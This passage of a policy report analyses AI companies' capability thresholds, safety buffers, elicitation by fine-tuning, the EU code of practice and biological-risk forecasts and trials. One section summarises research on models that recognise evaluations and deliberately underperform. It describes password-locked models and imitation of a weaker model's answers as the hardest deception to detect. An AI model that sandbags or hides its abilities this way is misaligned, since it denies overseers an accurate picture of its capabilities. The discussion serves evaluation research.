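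On tasks with long answers, such as coding or mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. On a task that involved explaining mistakes in code, the models never recovered their full score. Fine-tuning on one type of problem often unlocked others as well, even when the researchers had locked them with different passwords.

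The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. With examples from a weak model, performance ended up above the weak model's level but below the hidden level, however many examples there were. When the researchers had only poor examples but could recognize a good answer, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the hidden ability, provided the examples weren't too poor.

These results support making fine-tuning a standard part of dangerous-capability tests, because it takes few resources and can uncover a lot of hidden ability. But it only recovers what a model can already do, so it doesn't measure what the model could do with new tools or a better scaffold, which account for several of the large gains above. It is also least dependable for abilities that exceed human experts', since nobody can write good examples to train on.

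### Why reasoning models weakened compute as a unit

Effective compute is a useful unit as long as most progress comes from the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text. In September 2024, a month before Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model. Such models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning after the main run, and those gains hardly show in how well they predict text.

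In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported applying only reinforcement learning to an already trained model. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 16% to 71%, and to 87% when it answered each question many times and submitted the most common answer. A measure based only on the model's main training run would have shown no change.

Anthropic's 2023 definition of effective compute was meant to include improvements in fine-tuning, but the measurement it suggested would have missed most of them. In version 2.2, Anthropic acknowledged this difficulty and used effective compute to track the main training run and calendar time to account for post-training improvements, because it had no better way to measure them.

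Calendar time is a good substitute only if progress is steady. The leading models' scores on Epoch AI's capability index have risen more than twice as fast since reasoning models arrived as they did before, so a six-month interval now covers more than twice as much progress.

A reasoning model's ability also depends more on how much computation a user devotes to each answer. Davidson and colleagues had described an early version of this, in which a small coding model that produced a million candidate programs per problem outperformed a model that was trained with 100 times as much computation but produced only a thousand. A model's distance to a threshold therefore depends partly on the attacker's budget. In 2023 Anthropic allowed roughly $1,000 per attempt at its autonomy tasks, about the cost of an expert's working day, and told testers to raise this amount to account for known improvements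 they had not yet built in. An attacker seeking a single valuable result might spend far more.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) studied how larger compute budgets improve performance, using longer outputs, summaries of earlier work and repeated submissions. The improvement was small on a set of health questions, possibly because those depend on knowledge that more thinking can't supply. A developer therefore can't use the same conversion from budget to ability for every threshold. The study treats its results as a lower bound because it tried only one scaffold and no elaborate search.

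### The case for and against a fixed buffer

A numerical threshold set in advance is hard to reinterpret later. When a model trips an alarm shortly before a planned release, a company has a strong incentive to decide that the test was too sensitive. Version 1.0 let Anthropic act on that conclusion only after pausing training, analyzing the risk, writing new tests and updating the published policy with its board's approval. An argument that a model is "sufficiently far" away leaves much more room for judgment when the pressure to release is greatest.

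A fixed rule is also simple, and an auditor can check part of it. Training records would show whether a company had tested after every fourfold rise in effective compute, so long as it had an agreed way to count algorithmic improvements. Nobody could check the sixfold buffer this way, because Anthropic would have needed to know both the effective compute at which its tests gave a warning and the amount at which the dangerous ability appeared. It could have learned the second only by training a model that had the ability.

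Barnett and Thiergart object to safety buffers of any size. A buffer depends on easier, precursor abilities appearing well before dangerous ones, and they see little evidence that this happens. The dangerous abilities could follow in less time than the interval between tests. Both kinds could also appear together, for instance if a single improvement in elicitation unlocks them. And however many tests a model fails, the results can't prove that it is far from the threshold, because a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

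Barnett and Thiergart are right that a buffer guarantees nothing, and the jump from 5% to 71% is the sort of event they have in mind. That is a reason not to rely on a buffer alone, but a wider buffer still catches more of the gradual cases and more of the small jumps. They also accept that tests can work against misuse if the testers are better than the attackers at bringing out dangerous abilities, which is more realistic when the attackers are amateurs than when they are governments.

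Anthropic might have done better to keep a numerical buffer, publish its assumptions about growth, assessment time and later gains, and revise the number as new measurements came in. Its 2024 complaint that specific methods go out of date applies to this rule too, but an outdated number with stated assumptions is easier to correct than a judgment without any. Choosing a unit would still have been difficult once reasoning models arrived.

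### Models that recognize tests or underperform in them

All of these margins depend on the assumption that a model's score reflects its best effort under the test conditions. Anthropic saw an early sign of trouble with this assumption when it tested Claude 3 Opus on retrieval from long documents. Staff hid a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated texts. The model found the sentence and added that someone might have inserted it as a joke or to see whether the model was paying attention.

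Recognizing a test is harmless in itself, but a model would need this ability, among others, to hide what it can do. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, cite evidence that leading models can already recognize some evaluations, behave differently in them and imitate less capable systems. To find out whether testers would notice deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, they set two teams against each other. One team prepared five versions of a 70-billion-parameter model and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless a password was present. The other three had no such training, but the team gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the other team.

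In the first phase, the investigators had 160 working hours and could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the two underperformers and wrongly labelled all three honest models as underperforming. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could also train the models. They classified two of the five correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model honest.

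Training was much better at restoring ability than at identifying which models were deliberately underperforming. Training on one correct demonstration from the test brought both underperforming models back to full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so they were wrongly flagged. These errors matter little for a decision about a threshold, because the developer needs to know what a model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier score. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on examples from the test before relying on the results.

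A wider buffer cannot replace this. The most successful deception in the game came from training a model to copy a weaker model's actual answers. Such a model gets the weaker model's score however capable it becomes, so the error grows as the model improves and can exceed any margin.

The remedy also has limits. Abilities that researchers lock with a password may be easier to recover than those a model withholds on its own. Training on examples from other tests didn't work. The game also used questions with clear right answers, but a developer may have no correct demonstration to train on for a long cyberattack or an experiment with a pathogen.

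## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and the margins in the European code of practice

Google DeepMind also builds its safety policy around a buffer, but it has not published the buffer's size. It calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, its staff analyze the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and identify the minimum capability each would require. Version 3.1 of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, and AI research. It also sets lower "tracked" levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

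### How the alerts work

Google DeepMind runs early-warning evaluations to see how close a model is to a critical level. These evaluations test abilities that matter for particular routes to harm. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each critical level, meant to give warning if a model might reach that level before the next assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) states the assumption that if a model stays below the alert threshold, no model developed before the next regular test will reach the critical level.

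Under the margin formula, the alert has to cover capability growth during one testing interval. Testers try to narrow the elicitation gap by giving models the tools and computing time that real users would have. But the definition leaves out the time needed to install safeguards. If an alert goes off at the last test before the model reaches the capability threshold, the company may have only one interval to get them ready.

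The interval between tests has become less definite. In 2024, Google DeepMind planned to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. In version 2.0, from February 2025, it planned only to test its strongest models "regularly". Version 3.1 requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need one only if they are materially more capable in a way that could undermine the case for releasing them.

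After an alert, the company assesses how far the model is from the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually includes better protection against theft and misuse. If progress is too fast for the buffer, the company may test more often or move the alert. If the model turns out to be far from the critical level, it may also update the alert threshold, which in practice could mean raising it. This can be reasonable, because an alert that has gone off once will usually go off for every stronger model and stop being informative. But a company could also raise the threshold to avoid inconvenient alerts, and outsiders would find that hard to notice because Google DeepMind's reports don't give the scores at which its alerts go off.

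For AI research, Google DeepMind also looks at how much its models have sped up its own work. An attacker might try harder than the testers to get a model's help with a weapon, but the company doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort into AI research than it does. The elicitation gap should therefore be smaller for this threshold than for the others.

### The alerts from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

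Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the first alert, for cyberattacks, in spring 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported a second alert that August, for biological and related weapons. The table shows the main results through July 2026. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a human-written solution.

| Model | Cyberattacks | Biological, chemical and related weapons | AI research (RE-Bench) |
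|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Alert reached | Below alert | Below alert |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Alert reached; 4 of 12 hard challenges | Alert reached; critical level not ruled out | 0.96, below alert |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Alert reached; 11 of 12 hard challenges, 0 of 13 full attacks | Below alert, under a new definition | 1.04, below alert |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Alert reached; better than Gemini 3 Pro, no score given | Below alert | 1.27, below alert |
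| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026, and 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | Below critical level in extra tests | Inferred from Gemini 3.1 Pro | Inferred from Gemini 3.1 Pro |

The 12 hard cyber challenges are at the level of an experienced professional, and a model counts as solving one if it succeeds in at least one of many attempts. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. The August card gave 4 instead of 6, perhaps because Google DeepMind later changed the set of challenges and the number of attempts.

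The test was close to saturation, with 11 of 12 challenges solved. Google DeepMind had expected this and commissioned 13 harder challenges, each simulating a whole attack with stages such as getting into a network, mapping it and breaking into a second machine. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, which the company took as confirmation that the model was below the critical level.

A score of 0 out of 13 supports that conclusion but, as with the ten-step task, it is a poor measure of the remaining distance. *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk on Google DeepMind's tests, describes a related gap. The early-warning tests are meant to trigger an alert some time before an ability becomes critical, and the speaker says that tests at the critical level itself need more work. After an alert, a developer most needs those critical-level tests.

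Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyberattacks than its predecessor, but its model card doesn't give the size of the improvement. The card reports that Deep Think mode, which uses more computation per answer, did considerably worse than the model without it once cost was taken into account, and no better even with a lot of computation. This is some evidence that an attacker couldn't reach the critical level simply by paying for more computation, at least with Google DeepMind's setup.

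The biological alert of August 2025 rested mostly on expert judgment. Eight internal and seven external experts tried to get help from Deep Think with each stage of an attack and estimated how much that help would improve an attacker's chances. They thought the model was substantially more helpful than a web search for some stages. Google DeepMind couldn't rule out that the model had reached the critical level, so it released Deep Think with safeguards, including blocking dangerous answers and monitoring use. By November, the company had concluded from further analysis that the model had not reached that level.

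Gemini 3 Pro then stayed below the biological alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on questions about laboratory work and about equally well on troubleshooting virology experiments. Google DeepMind had revised its framework in September 2025 to focus on expected harm in the real world, and it considered the new alert better calibrated. It may be right, since its experts found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved time and left out details an attacker would need. But the change of definition is the most likely reason that the model did not trigger the alert.

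For the Flash models of 2026, Google DeepMind ran extra cyber tests but relied on Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in other areas. Its *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) both justify this by saying that the newer model had no material gains in the areas the framework covers. For AI research, the published benchmarks make this hard to accept without more evidence. On MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43%. On a test of long software tasks, they scored 49% and 12%. These gains are a good reason to run the full assessment, though they don't prove that the model was near a critical level.

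Delays to the next large model prolonged this reliance. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reported in July that Gemini 3.5 Pro was still unreleased. Google DeepMind (2026) stated on 26 August that it had also evaluated Gemini 3.7 Flash, and that neither this model nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached any tracked or critical level.

The AI research alert is the hardest to interpret when a model doesn't trigger it. In 2025 Google DeepMind argued that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of a researcher's work, so a model with a low score is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. That argument was reasonable at a score of 0.96 but is weaker at 1.27. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a training script from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. The RE-Bench score was still below the alert, but outsiders don't know where the alert is set, so they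 can't tell whether the next model would trigger it.

Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced the first Gemini 4 model on 30 September 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the model's effect on AI research as a whole, as well as its benchmark results. It finds no significant end-to-end acceleration, with humans still involved, although some parts of the work are becoming automated. By those findings, the model had reached neither of Google DeepMind's critical levels for AI research, which require substantially faster AI progress or the full automation of a research team's work. The report also examines whether the model recognises biological and chemical tests or deliberately underperforms in them, the problem that Taylor and colleagues studied.

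Models can also follow one another quickly. Four weeks after the Argon announcement, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented a stronger model with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" capabilities. A buffer based on the usual interval of several months between large models would have been larger than needed here, unless the second model brought an unusually large jump.

### How much warning the alerts gave

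By late August 2026, about 15 months after the first cyber alert and almost 13 after the biological one, Google DeepMind had not declared that any of its models had reached a critical level. The alerts' lead time therefore could not yet be measured.

The wait does show that the cyber alert was early. The alert was supposed to mean that a model might reach the critical level before the next assessment, but at least five later models stayed below it. An early alert isn't necessarily bad. This one led Google DeepMind to test more often, prepare harder challenges and add safeguards, but it also meant more than a year of precautions that may not yet have been necessary.

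The biological alert gave no usable warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not set it off, so under the buffer's logic, the next models should have been safely below the critical level. A few months later, Deep Think set off the alert and might already have reached the critical level. The later analysis indicates that it had not, but nobody knew that when the model was released. Safeguards that were ready at launch protected the public in the meantime.

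Even a declared crossing would be hard to score, because Google DeepMind changed the critical levels after the alerts had gone off.

| Critical level | Definition in August 2025 | Definition in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | Cuts the cost or resources of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
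| Help with biological and related weapons | Substantially increases a low-resourced actor's ability to cause mass casualties | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Acceleration of AI research | Can speed up, or has sped up, AI progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Has sped up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates |

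If a model crosses the new cyber level, the time elapsed since spring 2025 will reflect both the growth in ability and the change in the threshold. The revision also removed the factor of ten and the doubling, two numbers that forecasters could have used to measure the distance to a threshold. The new AI research level is purely a lagging indicator, since a model reaches it only after the acceleration has happened.

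In April 2026 Google DeepMind reclassified another threshold. It had been an exploratory critical level, covering models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation that the company couldn't rule out their seriously undermining human control. Version 3.1 uses almost the same words for a tracked level, which ranks lower and calls for proportionate safeguards and regular risk assessments.

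### What the European code requires

Developers who sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commit to both a safety margin and a forecast. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Following the code's safety and security chapter is one way to show that they comply.

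Under that chapter, developers define risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. When deciding whether a risk is acceptable, they must include "a safety margin" that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must allow for improvements in ability after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that attackers get around. The first two correspond to the growth and elicitation terms of the margin formula. The code also mentions the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a developer that has repeatedly underestimated its models should widen its margin.

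Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro describes a margin of this kind, separate from the alert. When the company decides whether a model has reached a critical level, it allows for the limits of its tests and of its analysis of possible attacks. If it can't rule out that the model has reached the level, it applies safeguards as though the model had. The alert is meant to give the company time before a model reaches the level, while this margin covers uncertainty about whether the model already has.

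The forecast requirement, in effect an estimate of the time left until the next threshold, is more unusual. A developer's safety framework must estimate when the developer "reasonably foresee[s]" having a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other developers. The developer must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

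More than two dozen companies signed the code in summer 2025, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The legal obligations took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Its powers include fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

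Google DeepMind's public framework contains no estimate of when its models will reach a capability threshold, although the company revised it nine months after the code appeared. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which predates the code, has none either. The companies may still have made forecasts. Signatories give their full framework to the Commission's AI Office, and need to publish a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. But an unpublished forecast can't build a public track record, and outsiders can't derive a forecast from the published scores alone. For example, Google DeepMind's RE-Bench average rose by 0.31 between August 2025 and February 2026, but outsiders can't extrapolate a date from that without knowing the score that triggers the alert.

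### A margin without a size

The main criticism of both documents is that neither specifies how large the margin must be. Google DeepMind promises an adequate buffer and the code requires an appropriate margin, but almost any margin could fit those terms. Two developers with identical test results could make opposite decisions and both claim to comply. A regulator would struggle to prove either wrong, especially before any harm occurred.

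Defenders can reply that the science doesn't yet support a numerical margin. The Frontier Model Forum considers clear thresholds for extreme cyber risk inherently difficult to set, because new vulnerabilities keep appearing, old ones get fixed, and an advanced ability can become routine for cyber defenders. If the threshold is unclear, a precise distance below it means little. Google DeepMind likewise says that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic's short-lived sixfold buffer shows the risk of setting a precise margin too early.

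This is a good argument against writing one number into European law for every developer and every risk, but a weaker one for publishing no numbers at all. Where an alert depends on a test score, Google DeepMind must have some score in mind, and it must expect some rate of progress until the next test. If it published both, along with the testing interval, others could check after each new model whether the buffer had been wide enough. This would be useful because scores can rise quickly. Models went from solving 6 of the 12 hard cyber challenges to solving 11 within about half a year, so an alert set at 7 would have gone off only when nearly all the challenges had been solved.

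Publishing more could help attackers, which is why Google DeepMind keeps the details of its biological attack scenarios secret. It might also tempt a developer to tune its tests so that the results stay just below a public alert level. A regulator could still see the figures in confidence, and the Commission has been able to demand them since August 2026.

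## Biological weapons thresholds in 2025: expert forecasts and precautionary safeguards

Google DeepMind's biological alert of August 2025 followed similar decisions by Anthropic in May and OpenAI in July. Each company released a model with extra safeguards because the model might be able to help someone make a biological weapon, although none had established that it could. A few months earlier, most participants in a large survey had expected AI to reach one of the relevant capability levels only after 2030.

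### The survey and the virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes the survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.) The participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised that estimate for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a certain level of ability by early 2026, and predicted when AI would reach such levels.

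The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. A few other abilities raised the estimate by a similar amount. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, an organization that tests AI models for biological risks, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. AI had probably also reached another of the levels, a strong score on long written questions about biological threats.

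The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. The test has 279 questions, 172 of which require images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time with 4 statements and 0.1% with 10.

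The test is hard for people too. Experts answered only 21% of the text-only questions correctly, even though they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except AI and their colleagues. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites the result that first drew attention to the test, in which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists within their own specialties.

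SecureBio left explicitly hazardous material out of the test, so a high score shows practical knowledge related to the risk but not the ability to guide someone through an attack. In April 2025 OpenAI judged that o3 was below its own threshold for biology and that the model did not require the stronger safeguards, although the experts had associated o3's level on the test with a fivefold increase in risk.

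### Not knowing the present and misjudging the pace

Forecasters will predict too late a date if they underestimate either how good today's models are or the rate of progress, even if they get the other right. The survey's participants could have made either mistake or both.

The forecasters probably erred mostly because they didn't know how capable models already were, rather than because they misjudged the pace of progress. If six months passed between the survey and o3's result, someone who knew how far the models still had to go and expected them to need more than five years would have underestimated the pace more than tenfold. But the fastest and slowest doubling times in METR's original and revised trends differ by a factor of only about 2.4.

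There was also public evidence that models were already good at this kind of work. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025) reports results on 350 other multiple-choice virology questions from SecureBio. The average human score was 40%. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored about 41%, and the deep research model scored up to 62%.

Even someone who had followed these results closely could not have known how far the models were from the level in the survey. The institute collected the forecasts before it gave experts the test to establish a human baseline, so participants had to guess the top team's score as well as the models'.

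The two mistakes call for different remedies. Better growth estimates would have helped little, but testing current models and a few expert teams before the survey would have revealed most of the problem. The benchmark forecasts by Pimpale and colleagues started from measured scores, and their cybersecurity forecast was too late by about five months rather than five years.

### OpenAI's warnings and how much notice they gave

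OpenAI was much more accurate than the survey's participants, partly because it ran its own tests during training. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results, judges whether a model has reached a threshold and advises the company's leaders on whether to release it. The High level has a different definition for biology than for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) defines a High model as one that could meaningfully assist novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create biological or chemical threats.

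OpenAI began to warn in February 2025 that its models were close to this level:

| Date in 2025 | OpenAI's position | Time until the High decision |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Models "on the cusp" of High, expected to cross "in the near future" | 142 days |
| April | o3 and o4-mini below High | about 3 months |
| 18 June | Upcoming models expected to reach High; o3 still below it | 29 days |
| 17 July | ChatGPT agent treated as High | 0 days |

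The public therefore had nearly five months' notice from the first warning and four weeks from the detailed plan. Four weeks alone would have been far too short for assessment and installation, which took six months in the earlier hypothetical example. Five months is slightly less than that, but OpenAI already had something to build on in February. By June it had put early versions of the safeguards on o3 and other models, and had used them to fix problems in its human review process.

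Under its June plan, OpenAI would train its models to discuss sensitive biology in general terms without the detail a novice would need. Automated monitors would block suspicious answers and pass some cases to human reviewers. To test the system, OpenAI paired biologists with people who know how to break a model's safeguards, because biologists often lack that skill and the people who have it often can't judge whether an answer is dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes the company as saying it needed "near perfection".

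OpenAI's warnings were vague as forecasts. They included no date or probability, and "in the near future" could have meant anything from a few weeks to a year or more. OpenAI also decided for itself when the forecast had come true. The 142 days are the time between a warning and a precaution. Nobody knows when a model first had the dangerous ability, or whether ChatGPT agent had it.

The test results did not show a clear jump in capability. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the model did no better than earlier ones on the 350-question virology test. It got the best score of any OpenAI model so far on ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in laboratory protocols, but remained below the experts' median of 42%. SecureBio tried it on 15 questions from the Virology Capabilities Test that o3 usually failed, and it failed them too. On ten questions from World-Class Biology,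 a very hard test, chosen because they depended on searching the literature, it answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It argued that each recent improvement looked minor, but that together such improvements could carry a model across the threshold. This is a sound reason to act, because a company that waits for a single large improvement can move well past the threshold in small steps, with no obvious occasion to stop. In August OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High for the same reason, again without definitive evidence.

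### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had made a similar decision two months before OpenAI. Its threshold was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic could still argue that the model was far enough below this threshold. But the model had improved on related tests, and the company warned that future models might soon be near or past the threshold. After the release, it decided to protect its next frontier model with the level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, even if it hadn't determined that they were necessary.

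That model was Claude Opus 4, released about three months later. It did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to biological weapons, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Anthropic released Opus 4 while still working out whether it had reached the threshold, and noted that this assessment takes longer as models get closer. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, improved less and did not approach the threshold.

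Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the claim that a model was safe. Let a be the estimated ability of a model, u the uncertainty in that estimate and T the threshold. A developer that waits for proof of danger acts when even the low end of the estimate is past the threshold:

a − u ≥ T

A developer that requires proof of safety acts as soon as the high end reaches it:

a + u ≥ T

The gap between the two rules is 2u. If the uncertainty, u, is one doubling in either direction and ability doubles every four months, the developer that requires proof of safety acts eight months earlier. Anthropic's rule created a margin of this kind, although Anthropic did not express its uncertainty as a number. Unlike a fixed buffer, this margin widens automatically when the tests get less informative.

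This also makes it hard to stop applying the rule, as Anthropic found once its models passed most of the quick biology tests. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic had foreseen a "substantial period" when it couldn't rule out the risk even though models were not demonstrably close to the threshold. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the safeguards from Opus 4 if further study showed the model was below the threshold.

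The rule also leaves no time to install safeguards. If a developer discovers just before a release that it can't show enough distance from the threshold, it needs them at once. Anthropic's policy then allowed temporary measures, such as blocking answers or substituting a weaker model in the risky field. Anthropic didn't need these measures for Opus 4 because it had begun work on the new safeguards after the previous release and had paid outsiders to test them for weaknesses on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

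### Did high scores mean practical help?

Both companies' thresholds concern what a novice can do with a model, which a test of the model alone doesn't measure. Two studies published in February 2026 compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, and got quite different results.

Zhang and colleagues gave 57 people tasks from eight sets of computer-based biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Some tasks took up to 13 hours. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and those with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models alone often did better than the people using them, which means many participants were not using the models to their full ability.

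*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through a series of tasks without instruction. Half could use the leading models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters turned off. The main outcome was how many people completed all three core tasks.

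Only four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But 69% of the AI group succeeded at the cell-culture task, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group got further through the steps of nearly every task. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

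The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. Far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had expected, so it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. But the pooled estimate makes a large effect on a typical task unlikely. That estimate is about a third of the improvement that Zhang and colleagues measured on computer-based tests, using models of the same generation, and the two intervals come close but don't overlap. The tasks and participants also differed, so the ratio is rough.

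Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know which questions to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture to a model, and heavier users were no more successful on the cell-culture task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. If users' skill is what limits the help they get, that help could increase even if the models don't improve, as people get better at using them or someone builds tools that make them easier to use. A developer's safety margin would need to allow for this elicitation gap on the user's side.

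Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the trial's outcome. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, five times the actual share. Superforecasters came closest with a median of 16%, while virologists predicted 40%. Experts in the earlier survey had underestimated how fast test scores would rise, but those in this one overestimated how much AI would help with practical work, so a developer can't correct expert forecasts simply by moving every date earlier.

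Forecasters also seem to have given the virology test less weight once models had passed it. In the first survey, the median expert put the risk of a major epidemic in 2028 at 1.5% if AI reached the top team's level. Parry and colleagues asked about much the same risk after o3 had reached that level. The median answer was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after seeing the trial's results. The two surveys had different respondents, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is a reason to doubt that the test score alone justifies a fivefold increase in the estimated risk.

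### Acting early or waiting for proof

The laboratory trial could not establish whether the safeguards of 2025 were necessary. OpenAI's definition of the High level gives no figure for "meaningful" assistance. In the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic gave figures for its own trial of how much the model helped people with acquiring biological weapons. An improvement of about fivefold or more would mean significant additional risk, and one of 2.8-fold or less would keep the risk acceptable. The laboratory trial's estimate of 1.4 is well below both figures, but it measured success at different tasks, so it can't be compared with them directly. The laboratory results also came too late to guide the decision about Opus 4.

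This delay is typical of such trials. A co-author of the study, writing for METR (2026), reports that it took four people more than a year of dedicated work and cost $1.9 million, and that developers launched four new leading models in the meantime. Companies usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it. If a developer waited for a trial to prove that a model was dangerous, the model would probably have been on the market for months by then.

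The first survey allows a rough estimate of what such a delay could cost. In a scenario where AI enables half of all non-experts to synthesize influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk of a major epidemic at 1.25%. With protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the figure fell to 0.4%. The difference for an epidemic of 100,000 deaths is:

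(0.0125 − 0.004) × 100,000 = 850 expected deaths a year

That is about 70 a month. If a developer thinks there is a one in ten chance that its model has such an effect, each month without the safeguards adds about seven expected deaths. A worse epidemic would raise the figure. But part of the benefit comes from DNA screening, which AI developers don't control, and one company's safeguards do little if attackers can use another company's model. The trial also showed that the forecasts behind the calculation are uncertain.

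Early safeguards also have drawbacks. They sometimes block legitimate questions, including from people working on vaccines or biodefense, and the filters use extra computing power (a moderate amount, according to Anthropic). Anthropic also expected the security part of level 3 to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees. Developers can reduce the harm to research by exempting vetted users, as Anthropic planned to do from the start. OpenAI has since sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, a biology model, for trusted developers working on pandemic preparedness and other defenses.

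On balance, acting early was the better choice in 2025, because a company can loosen a filter that turns out to be too strict but can't undo an attack. Acting early also gives companies practice, which they need because the first version of a safeguard rarely works well. Almost 90% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, although most of them used models released before the new protections. The case for acting early would be weaker if the filters covered much more of biology, because they would hinder more research while the evidence that models give practical help remained modest.

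METR's contributor distinguishes between when to start building safeguards and when they must be in force. A high score on a test such as the virology one is a good reason to start building. To decide when the safeguards must be in force, the contributor proposes trials about twice a year to check what the quick tests' results mean, and accepts that a developer may sometimes run a somewhat higher risk for a few months between trials. This extra risk is tolerable only if the developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards, which it cannot do once anyone can download the model.

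## Cyberattack capability in 2025 and 2026: from failed test ranges to OpenAI's Critical level

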